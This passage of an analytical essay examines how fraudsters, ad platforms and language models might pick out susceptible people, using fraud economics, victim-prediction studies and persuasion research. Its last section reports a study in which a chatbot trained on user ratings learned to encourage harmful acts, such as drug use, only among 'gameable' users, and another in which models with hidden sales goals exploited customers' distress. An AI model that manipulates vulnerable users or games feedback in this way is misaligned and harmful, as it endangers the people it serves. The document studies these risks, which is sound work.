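Selection also becomes harder as potential victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the fraudster's filter has an AUC of 0.9 and a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. The most profitable strategy reaches 82% of potential victims when they make up one in ten people, but only 34% when they make up one in 100. A tenfold fall in the number of potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold. The rest escape because the fraudster can't profitably pick them out from everyone else.

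A new fraudster may also run out of money before finding a single victim. If each approach costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of this is about 60% for someone who starts with $10,000. Building an accurate filter takes many examples of victims, which are hard to collect without an accurate filter. Herley thought fraudsters would seldom solve this problem by pooling their results, because they compete with each other. But Epsilon's unit pooled records from several fraudulent clients and sold the resulting predictions back to them.

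Herley's account of the Nigerian emails is a theoretical model. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that it comes with no data on success rates. Beginners may be copying an easy, familiar format, mostly without success, while a smaller number of more plausible emails make more money. The objection is fair, because the model shows only that an absurd message could be the most profitable, and counting the emails that mention Nigeria can't settle whether it is.

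The argument also depends on conversation being expensive, and software that can keep up a correspondence makes it much cheaper. At $1 an approach, the fraudster in the example earns about $1 per person with or without the filter. At ten cents an approach, using the filter nearly halves the profit. Cheap automated conversation therefore reduces the need to select victims. It also increases their number, because a fraudster who approaches everyone reaches all the people who would pay instead of half of them. If Herley is right, opening messages should become more plausible as conversation gets cheaper, because each person who backs out costs the fraudster less.

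A fraudster who has to build trust over months, or pay people to collect the money, still has good reason to choose targets carefully. Suppose a false romance costs $500 in work per target and brings in $20,000 from one person in 1,000. A fraudster who approaches everyone loses $480 a head, while one who uses the same filter earns nearly $5. Even if automation cut the work to $50, the first would lose $30 a head and the second would earn about $9.50.

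### Advertising systems that find the audience

A fraudster who advertises on an online platform does not need to know anything about the audience, because the platform's software decides who sees each advertisement. In November 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to his article, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the documents note that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. Meta's software is designed to show people what interests them, and a click counts as a sign of interest.

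Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertisements in May 2026. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes Meta's description of how it chooses which advertisements to show each person. A system called Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of possible advertisements to a few thousand that might suit the person. Larger models then predict how valuable each would be to the person and the advertiser, and select which ones appear.

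The documents support the claim that people who click on fraudulent ads see more of them. This is narrower than the complaint's allegation that Meta "steers fraudulent ads to the most vulnerable victims". Some people who click are curious or careless and would never send money. But a click is also the first step towards paying, much like a reply to a Nigerian email, and the platform can learn from the clicks on all fraudsters' ads combined. The size of the effect is unknown.

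One document from December 2024 estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to those it suspected but didn't ban. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, all 100 would stay, including about 90 frauds. Meta faces its own version of Herley's trade-off, since blocking an honest advertiser by mistake costs it money.

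The higher prices probably reduce the number of people who see scams. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that scam reports fell in tests after the company introduced the higher prices. He also called the documents a "selective view" and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But in Herley's model, a higher cost per approach also gives the fraudster more reason to concentrate on the most likely victims.

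*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence on who sees such advertisements. The researchers paid 132 American Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded their advertisements for three months, and sorted more than 32,000 of these into categories. For the median participant, about 10% were problematic, which covered deceptive advertisements, clickbait, content that Facebook prohibits and sensitive subjects such as gambling. For some participants, the share was more than three times as high. Older participants saw deceptive advertisements and clickbait more often.

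The extension also collected Facebook's explanation of whom each advertiser had asked to reach. For 22% of the problematic advertisements, the advertiser had set no targeting beyond adults in the United States. The audiences for untargeted advertisements still differed by age and other characteristics, so Ali and colleagues attribute a significant part of the pattern to Facebook's software. Their panel was small, with only 44 people from Generation X or older, and the data covered only desktop computers. The study also didn't measure whether people who saw deceptive advertisements lost money to them.

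### Whose AI chooses the victims?

In the cases against Meta, the platform's own AI chooses who sees a scam. The complaint quotes an April 2026 report in *The New York Times* that Meta now uses AI to recommend which customers advertisers should pursue, whereas advertisers used to name their own targets. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scams. The state alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped fraudsters. Its examples include over 2,000 variants of an advertisement that offered to undo Alzheimer's within 45 days.

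Many of the allegations about AI concern help with writing rather than with finding victims. When a Reuters reporter set up deliberately dubious investment advertisements, Meta's tools offered ten new versions with AI-generated people and new text. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta suggested approving all ten so that its system could test them and spend the money on the best performers, but the reporter declined.

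Writing and selection are hard to separate in that example. A line about living from one pay cheque to the next attracts people who are short of money, as the Nigerian emails attract credulous people. If the system then favours the version that gets the most clicks, it can find people in financial trouble even if nobody asked it to.

These cases don't show whether criminals also use their own models to rank people. A gang that advertises on a large platform has little reason to, because the platform has far more data on who responds. A fraudster who contacts people directly, using stolen chat logs or a bought list, would have more use for such a model, particularly for a long scheme.

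### How well can anyone predict who will lose money?

Researchers who try to predict victims from surveys do much worse than the filter in Herley's argument would need to. *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a 2015 survey that asked 36,202 Chinese households whether they had encountered fraud in the past year, by telephone, text message, social media or other means, and whether they had lost money to it. About 59% had encountered fraud, and 6% of those had lost money.

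The researchers trained one random forest to identify households that had encountered fraud and another to identify which of those households had lost money to it. They gave the models 150 facts about each household, including age, education, debts, spending and appetite for risk.

| Study | What the model predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a household had encountered fraud | AUC 0.675 |
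| Xu and colleagues | Whether a household that encountered fraud lost money | AUC 0.577 |
| Yang and colleagues | What volunteers said about seven emails | Up to 89% accuracy |

An AUC of 0.577 is only slightly better than guessing. In the earlier example, one person in 1,000 would pay the fraudster $2,000. If the fraudster could predict who would pay with this accuracy, about two in 1,000 of the people with the highest 1% of scores would pay. Approaching each of them would cost $20, so the fraudster would still lose about $16 per person on average.

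The third row comes from *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or other private details. The researchers showed 1,105 volunteers four phishing emails and three genuine ones, asked which were phishing and whether they would click on the links, and classed each volunteer as easily deceived or not. They then used seven machine-learning methods to predict each volunteer's class from questionnaires on personality, knowledge and habits.

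The 89% accuracy looks more impressive than it is when compared with Xu and colleagues' figures. Accuracy depends on how common each answer is. A program that predicted that none of the Chinese households would lose money after encountering fraud would be right 94% of the time but find no victims. Yang and colleagues' volunteers also knew that they were judging emails, and a person who spots a fake in a test may still click on one when tired.

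A few psychological factors recur. *Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults* (Balakrishnan, Ahhmed and Basheer, 2025) found that Malaysians were more likely to say they had been victims if they scored higher on overconfidence, trusted people easily or were easily swayed by others. A one-unit rise in the overconfidence score was associated with about 1.45 times the odds, which would take a person's chance from the sample's average of 42% to about 51%. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that victims at a Chinese university were more gullible and less inclined to seek the truth than others there.

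The effects of other factors depend on the type of fraud. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found no difference between the sexes for fraud overall, but men were more likely to fall for investment, lottery and advertising fraud. People with little education encountered more loan and lottery fraud but less investment fraud. A single ranking of the population by susceptibility would therefore be a poor way for a fraudster to choose victims.

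### What the surveys mix together

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When awareness is not enough*, also stress that encountering fraud is different from falling for it. In the Chinese survey, households with more assets, debts and income encountered more fraud, but among households that had encountered it, finances made no significant difference to whether they lost money. Comparing victims with the whole population could easily lead researchers to conclude that wealth makes people gullible, when the difference reflects whom fraudsters approach, or who shops and invests enough to come across them.

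Asking about exposure first solves only part of this problem. A household that got one clumsy text message counts the same as one that dealt with a skilled caller every week. People also have to recognise a fraud to report it, so someone who still believes in a fake investment will say nothing happened.

The Malaysian questionnaire combined even more experiences in a single question, which asked whether people had been a victim of any online fraud activity and gave being scammed, a data breach and identity theft as examples. A data breach can happen to someone who did nothing wrong, so it is weak evidence of how easily that person is deceived.

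Balakrishnan et al. and Huang et al. both measured personality after the fraud. Losing money may change how trusting or self-controlled people think they are, and Huang et al. say their data can't establish whether the traits or the fraud came first. Huang et al. also dropped 199 of the 608 people who reported being defrauded because they failed attention checks. Judging by their numbers, they dropped nobody from the comparison group for that reason. If inattentive people are easier to defraud, the study removed some of the most informative victims.

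Shame may also keep victims from reporting fraud. Jane Isay, a retired book editor who nearly lost $35,000 to a fraudster at 81, told Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026), "I felt so stupid." Older Americans reported losses of nearly $7.75 billion to the FBI for 2025, while the Federal Trade Commission estimated that they had actually lost up to $119.5 billion, more than 15 times as much.

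Under-reporting can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 8% of older people and 6% of younger people lose money to fraud, but only half of the older victims admit it, compared with three-quarters of the younger ones. A survey would show rates of 4% for older people and 4.5% for younger people, and a model trained on it would wrongly predict that younger people are more likely to lose money.

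### Are older people the most susceptible?

This common belief has some support, but the difference is small. In the Chinese survey, people who had encountered fraud were on average about three years younger than people who had not. Among those who had encountered it, people who lost money were a little over two years older than people who didn't. Age accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in who lost money. The survey recorded the age of the person who knew most about the household's finances, who may not have been the one the fraudster deceived.

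Large total losses among older people don't show that they are easier to deceive, because they often have more savings to lose and fraudsters may approach them more. The Justice Department found that Epsilon's clients disproportionately harmed the elderly and other vulnerable people, but those clients had bought lists of likely responders, so the victims' ages partly reflect whom the schemes wrote to. Ali and colleagues' Facebook panel also points to greater exposure among older users, whereas the Chinese survey found the opposite. Both can be true, because older people may use the internet less but see more deceptive advertisements when they are online.

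Young people are frequent victims too. Of the Malaysians in Balakrishnan and colleagues' first survey, 70% were aged 18 to 26, and 42% of the whole sample reported being a victim, though under that very broad definition. Averages also may not show a smaller group of older people whose judgment has declined and who are in far more danger than others their age. A fraudster who selected by age alone would mostly find people outside that group.

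### Using the same predictions to protect people

Xu and colleagues suggest that models like theirs could be useful in banking apps, but most of the people flagged would not be victims. Their model of losses caught 55% of victims in a test sample where half the people were victims. Among all households that encountered fraud, only 6% lost money. The model would flag about 41% of these households, and only about 8% of those flagged would be victims. If a bank sent warnings on this basis, its customers would soon learn to click through them, as Block fears.

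Banks have better information than a survey because they see the money move. The man who deceived Isay told her to withdraw $35,000 in cash before thieves could take it. The first branch she visited didn't have enough, and by the time she reached the second, someone had alerted the head teller. The caller was still listening on Isay's phone, so the teller wrote her a note saying this was a scam and the bank had called the police. Isay was the third person the teller had seen caught in the same fraud that day.

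The teller was responding to an event and didn't need to judge Isay's personality. Suppose one in 200 large cash withdrawals is due to fraud, and a few questions at the counter would stop half of those. At $35,000 a withdrawal, asking everyone saves an average of $87.50 per customer, far more than a few minutes of a teller's time cost. A profile of the customer, such as the one Dong and Wu hope to build from NatWest's transactions, could still help a bank decide how hard to press someone who insists nothing is wrong.

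As another defence, Herley proposes wasting fraudsters' time with decoys who look like good targets but will never pay. Volunteers known as scam-baiters already do this by hand. Herley calculates that, with an AUC of 0.9 and a gain of 20 times the cost, cutting the density of potential victims from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would reduce the share of the population defrauded 45-fold. But decoys lower the density by enlarging the population, not by removing potential victims, so the number of people defrauded would fall only about 4.5-fold. This would take roughly nine convincing decoys for every person. Cheap automated conversation makes that less far-fetched than in 2012, but it also lowers the fraudster's cost of talking to a decoy.

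Lists of past victims can also help protect people. Under Epsilon's agreement, an administrator used records of the schemes' victims to contact them directly. By the time of the 2024 sentences, the compensation effort had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people. The AARP Foundation used such lists for its warning calls too. Fraudsters and banks can both identify past victims without predicting anything about their personality, which is true of few other groups.

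## Can language models predict who will be persuaded?

A persuader without a list of past victims or donors has to predict who will respond. Uplift models can do that only with data on how thousands of people responded to the message. Language models might be able to do it without such data because their training includes so much writing by and about people. Researchers have tested several related abilities, but hardly anyone has tested whether a model can rank people by susceptibility.

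### Changed minds on Reddit

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta", so the forum holds thousands of labelled successes and failures. In 2016, Chenhao Tan and colleagues set up the task of predicting these outcomes and also tried to predict whose opinions were malleable. Later work has mostly asked whether a particular comment will succeed with a particular person.

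In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) give a language model a post, one comment and a profile of the post's author, and ask it to predict whether the comment would change the author's mind. To produce the profile, one model writes a search query, such as whether the author values individual choice over collective benefit in health care. A search tool uses the query to find a few of the author's old posts and comments, and another model summarises them. Park and colleagues trained the query-writing and summarising models to favour queries and profiles that led to correct predictions.

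| Model making the prediction | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. It can rise simply because a model answers yes more often, whereas that change alone does not affect the AUC. Adding the profile raised the AUC slightly for the two Llama models but did not raise it for GPT-4o mini. Llama-3.3-70B got most of its predictive ability from the post and the comment alone.

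Simpler ways of using the history often made predictions worse. When Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B an author's latest 500 posts and comments without summarising them, its F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.33 with no history. Profiles that listed only demographic facts did worse than the trained profiles.

This mainly tests whether a model can predict which comment will work on a given person, which is what tailoring needs. Park and colleagues kept only posts with at least one successful comment and at least one unsuccessful one. Everyone in the data was therefore persuadable on the topic they had posted about, so there were no stubborn people for a model to distinguish from open-minded ones.

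People who post on the forum have also chosen to have an opinion challenged, perhaps when they already doubted it, so they differ from the people a campaign or swindler would target. Commenters choose which posts to answer, so the best arguers may gather around certain topics. A correct prediction may therefore reflect a strong comment, a wavering author or a subject on which people readily change their minds, and the data can't be used to separate these explanations. Some authors would have changed their minds without the comments, but there is no control group to show how many. Some also probably award deltas out of courtesy.

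### Guessing where voters stand after a debate

An earlier test used debate.org, a defunct website where people read debates and voted on which side they agreed with before and after. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave four language models a voter's demographic details and beliefs and asked whether the voter was for, against or undecided. They presented this as a quick substitute for experiments on how well models could target political messages.

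In a test on 751 votes about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, GPT-4 correctly guessed 44.4% of voters' positions after the debate. Paid online workers got 39.9%, and random guessing would get 33.3%. For positions before the debate, GPT-4 got 42.8%, while a conventional machine-learning model trained on answers from other voters on the same website got 58.3%.

Both guesses mainly test whether a model can infer people's opinions from their traits, rather than whether it can predict who will be persuaded. Suppose a voter opposed the death penalty before the debate and just as firmly afterwards. A model that guesses "against" both times is right twice, but this voter is a poor target for persuasion. The site recorded both positions, so researchers could have scored models on predicting who switched, but Rescala and colleagues scored the two positions separately.

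### Simulated participants

Another approach is to have a language model answer as if it were a particular person, once after reading the message and once without it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the effect on simulated person i as

τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the person's description and g is the model's answer with the message (1) or without it (0). Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference seems to vanish, because both outcomes are now available for the same person. But this person is simulated, and a real person with the same description may respond quite differently.

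Language models can simulate people's survey answers realistically. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built simulations from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Language models' predictions are less consistently realistic when they have less information about a person. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) gave GPT-4 short descriptions of Americans, asked it to predict facts about them, and calculated how many real examples a conventional model would need to do as well. The conventional model would need at least 590 examples to predict whether a person owned their home and at least 41 for drinking. GPT-4's guesses about smoking had no detectable value.

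*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether realistic answers from language models also lead to accurate treatment effects. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or nothing. The outcomes, all on scales from 0 to 100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how much of a tedious task people would do to have trees planted.

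Li and Ji gave three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a description of each participant's age, gender, country, education, household goods, politics and beliefs about scientific consensus. They also included any message the participant had received. They compared the models' simulated answers with predictions from two kinds of regression.

| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in the treatment effect |
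|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors on the average effects were twice as large. The comparison favours the regressions, because Li and Ji fitted them to other participants' answers in the same experiment, including those of people who had received the messages. The language models were given only the descriptions and the text.

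The effects measured in people are also noisy. Li and Ji calculated them separately for each country and message, which leaves about 80 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would shift an observed effect by nearly 4 points on average. Much of the regressions' error may therefore be noise that no method could predict, but the models' error is too large to be mostly noise.

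Making the models' answers more realistic could make their estimates of treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the answers of six similar people to each prompt, individual errors fell to between 22.8 and 25.0 points, but the error in the treatment effect rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about planting trees, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

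By contrast, asking the models to reason first about each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation cut the error in the treatment effect to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, not far from the regressions' error, but didn't consistently improve individual answers. So the 9-point error was partly due to Li and Ji's original prompt. A researcher who could check predictions only against untreated people would probably have picked the wrong prompt.

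### How accurate answers can produce a wrong ranking

Li and Ji compared average effects. Choosing whom to target is even harder, and hypothetical predictions for the charity's list of 1,000 regular donors, 1,000 lapsed donors and 8,000 strangers show why.

| Group | Real rate of giving without and with a call | Real effect | Predicted rate without and with a call | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
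| Regular donors | 80%, 82% | 2 points | 75%, 87% | 12 points |
| Lapsed donors | 20%, 35% | 15 points | 25%, 30% | 5 points |
| Strangers | 1%, 2% | 1 point | 1%, 2% | 1 point |

Every predicted rate is within five points of the true rate, and the predicted average effect across the list, 2.5 points, is exactly right. Yet a charity that followed the predictions would make its 500 calls to regular donors and gain 10 gifts instead of 75. The effect in each group is a small difference between two much larger rates, so errors that are small relative to the rates can reverse the order of the effects.

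Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a model by Perkowski of when simulations give the right average effect. Each simulated answer equals the person's real one plus some errors:

answer with the message = Yᵢ(1) + ηᵢ + β₁ + noise

answer without it = Yᵢ(0) + ηᵢ + β₀ + noise

ηᵢ is the model's error about person i, such as always overestimating Ruth's generosity. This error is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract them. β₁ and β₀ are errors that the wording of each prompt causes for everyone. If they are equal, they cancel too, and the estimated average effect is correct.

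Perkowski's model assumes that the message has the same effect on everyone, so no one is more susceptible than anyone else. If effects varied, a shared error of β₁ − β₀ would bias the estimated average effect but not the ranking of people by susceptibility, because it would shift everyone's estimate by the same amount. Errors that depend on both the person and the message can distort the ranking, as when a language model exaggerates how much a call moves regular donors in particular. Hullman and colleagues explain that such errors must average to zero for the average effect to be right. For the ranking to be right, they must also be small or unrelated to the real effects.

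A model could misjudge individuals badly and still be useful to someone with a long list of people to choose from. Suppose the real effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the model's person-specific errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and are unrelated to the effects. The correlation between predicted and real effects is then 4/√(4² + 12²), or about 0.32. By the earlier formula, choosing the top 10% would gain 2.2 points, more than the 1.4 points in the charity's better case.

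But a language model's errors are probably related to who people are. Among Li and Ji's real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with effort to plant trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values and beliefs. The model greatly overstated how closely people's effort matches their belief. A campaign that relied on it might target committed believers even if they were no easier to persuade to act than anyone else.

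Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages to argue for the opposite side. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on planting trees showed no consistent pattern. If a model's predictions about action don't consistently reflect which side a message argues for, the model will have difficulty predicting which people the message will move to act.

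### Good forecasts of average effects

Other studies have found that models predict average effects well. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 American survey experiments, which had 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation was also strong for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85.

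This is more consistent with Li and Ji's results than it may seem. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects, which increases the error in points but doesn't lower the correlation. The 70 experiments also covered many subjects, and strong treatments are easier to tell from weak ones when they have little in common. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of experts, on a second set of 15 very large studies, each of which typically compares many treatments for one purpose.

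The best evidence on frontier models comes from a more recent paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and compared the forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. The models had no web access. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations.

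Part of any forecast error comes from chance in the studies themselves. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 55% lower than the error from predicting the mean effect in the other papers. The models also gave a range for each forecast, and their errors were generally larger when the range was wider. Newer models did somewhat better than GPT-5.1, the oldest in the test, so results from GPT-4o-mini are not conclusive evidence of what current models can do.

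All these results show skill at predicting which treatments have larger effects. A campaign could use that skill to pick the best of ten messages before testing any of them. But picking the best 500 people for one message requires predicting differences between people within an experiment, which are usually smaller than differences between experiments. For a yes/no outcome on which people split evenly, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. That is more than the 2-point spread in effects on voting intention that Coppock and colleagues estimated for campaign advertisements. As with β₁ − β₀, though, an error that is the same for every voter wouldn't affect the ranking.

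### Subgroups and individuals

There is little evidence on whether language models can predict differences between people, as opposed to average effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The lower figure is discouraging because a difference in susceptibility is an interaction between a message and a trait. However, many interactions in psychology are between two features of the situation, and interactions are also harder to reproduce with human participants.

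Some of Vivalt's questions were about effects on subgroups, but the paper gives no separate score for them. The main results leave out 60 questions about how an effect changes with a continuous characteristic, such as age or income. These questions are the closest to what a persuader needs to know. Vivalt reports that including them hardly changes the overall error, but there are so few that predictions on them could be much worse than on the rest without noticeably changing it.

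Li and Ji compared how much the models misjudged men and women, people on the left and right, and people aged 18 to 24 and over 65. They did not report whether the models ranked these groups correctly by susceptibility.

Training on past experiments could help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In new studies, their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. To learn who responds to what, a model would need data like these, which show how different people answered under different conditions. But the reported gains are in how realistic the answers are, and Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that more realistic answers lead to better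 rankings.

A language model can also assist a conventional method. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, start with a program that estimates treatment effects from data on treated and untreated people. Where its estimates are unstable, they prompt a language model to describe what might make a person sensitive to the treatment, then convert the language model's internal state into extra inputs for the program. On four standard test datasets, this improved ten kinds of program in most settings. The improvement suggests that language models hold some useful knowledge about who responds to treatments in general. But the programs still learned from people's outcomes, so it doesn't show what a language model could do on its own.

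*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* comes closest to asking the right question directly. In its example, the model is asked how getting Medicaid, US public health insurance for people on low incomes, would change how often a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee visits a doctor. The paper explains how researchers could check such answers against a randomised trial, but reports no results from doing so.

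### Working out what a person wants

A chatbot can ask questions instead of relying on a profile. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model does this. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want, and planning with it means using that understanding to change what they think or do.

In one game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader has all nine facts about the proposals, and the target is missing four. Learning two of the missing facts would make the target prefer the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would make it prefer another. To succeed, the persuader has to find out what the target values and already knows, and then reveal only some of the facts. In one version the persuader can see what the target values and knows,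 and in the other it has to ask or infer.

The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it was given the information, but did no better than chance when it had to find the information itself. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When the targets were human, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 was given the information.

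So a model can persuade people without working out what they think. Moore and colleagues attribute part of o3's success to the human targets, who could be cooperative or susceptible to rhetoric in ways the program was not. But each persuader was assigned a target, so the experiment didn't test whether o3 could pick out the people who were easier to persuade. o3 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better at asking the right questions.

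A language model with poor theory of mind could also still be good at selecting targets. A charity can learn from its records that lapsed donors respond best, even if it doesn't know why, and a language model could have picked up similar patterns from its training data.

### Detecting persuasion as it happens

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) looked for signs of persuasion inside a language model. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. They fitted probes for Llama-3.2-3b, a small model, on about 100 invented conversations of each kind, such as successful and unsuccessful attempts at persuasion. They then tested the probes on real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity.

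The probes distinguished donors from non-donors best around the middle of these conversations, roughly where the persuasion took place, and did much worse during the opening small talk. In one conversation, the estimated chance of success fell sharply when the person said "I just can't see doing that", then rose again at "Have a nice day!"

This mostly detects something that has already happened, whereas a persuader choosing whom to approach needs a prediction before the conversation starts. The personality probes had a similar problem. In one failed persuasion attempt, the neuroticism estimate was highest just when the person was refusing to donate, so the probe may have been measuring the refusal. Jaipersaud and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write extra examples of failed persuasion because the datasets had too few. A probe could classify some of these correctly by recognising AI-written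 text.

Even late detection could help a persuader who runs many conversations at once. A fraudster who pays people to take over from a chatbot could hand them only the targets who seem to be giving in. This would select targets without a profile, but the study did not test it.

### The missing experiment

Researchers would need a randomised trial of a persuasive message to test whether a model can choose targets, with a control group and results published only after the model's training data ended. They would give the model the message and what they knew about each participant before the trial, but no outcomes, and ask it to rank the participants by how much the message would influence them. If the ranking is better than chance, the difference in outcomes between people who got the message and people who didn't should be larger near the top of the ranking than near the bottom.

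The model's ranking would also have to beat some simple alternatives. One ranks people by how likely they are to act anyway, since a model could easily confuse likely givers with persuadable ones. Another selects people by a single fact, such as party or past giving. A third uses a conventional model trained on part of the trial, and comparing it with the language model would show how much response data the language model can replace.

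No published study appears to have tested whether a frontier model can predict how much a message will persuade each person. Li and Ji came close, with random assignment, a description of every participant and a simulated answer for each, but they simulated each person only in the condition that person had been in. Simulating all 59,508 people both with and without a message would give a predicted effect for each, which researchers could then check against the real answers. The data are public, so this would mainly require computing time. However, a current model's training data may include the experiment's average results.

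Survey descriptions may also give a model too little information. Companies that run chatbots hold months of conversation with each user, so a trial that used participants' chat logs, with their consent, would better reflect what those companies could do.

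## Do language models treat vulnerable users differently?

Vulnerable people come to chatbots and often describe their troubles, so a chatbot doesn't need to pick them from a list. How it treats them depends on its propensities, which are separate from its skill at predicting who will be persuaded. In experiments with simulated users, a model learned to give harmful answers only to the users who rewarded such answers, and most models with a hidden sales goal used a customer's distress or lack of money as a sales argument.

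### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Companies that run chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and can train their models to earn more approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated this loop:

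1. The model talked to simulated users, each with their own problem.
2. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. They adjusted the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, then started again with the adjusted model.

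In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things such as gambling, drugs or theft. Users whom the researchers called "gameable" gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others preferred sound advice. When all the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few training rounds. When only 2% were gameable, it still learned to encourage those users, while giving the rest sound advice.

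This happens because of how users rate the model. A model that encourages everyone gets bad ratings from 98% of users, and one that encourages nobody gets mediocre ratings from the other 2%. A model gets the highest total rating by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2%, so training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

Williams and colleagues gave a model trained with 10% gameable users the same message twice. In it, a restaurant owner, exhausted and three days off methamphetamine, asked whether to take a little to get through the week. The model urged him to take "a small hit" when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise and meditation when it described him as open to other ways of managing stress. In the harmful case, the model's written reasoning included the aim to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming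 back to therapy". The researchers acknowledge that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### What gave the users away

The profiles made it easy for the model to identify which users would approve of bad advice, because they described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Williams and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which they removed or replaced these descriptions. Half the users in these tests were gameable.

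| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| No profile, but a fairly clear difference in their opening messages | The model learned to target them faster than with the original profiles |
| No profile, and opening messages that were hard to tell apart | It struggled with one exchange but had no trouble with two |
| Identical opening messages, so only their later replies could differ | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |
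| Favourite colour, red or blue | It learned faster than with the original profiles |

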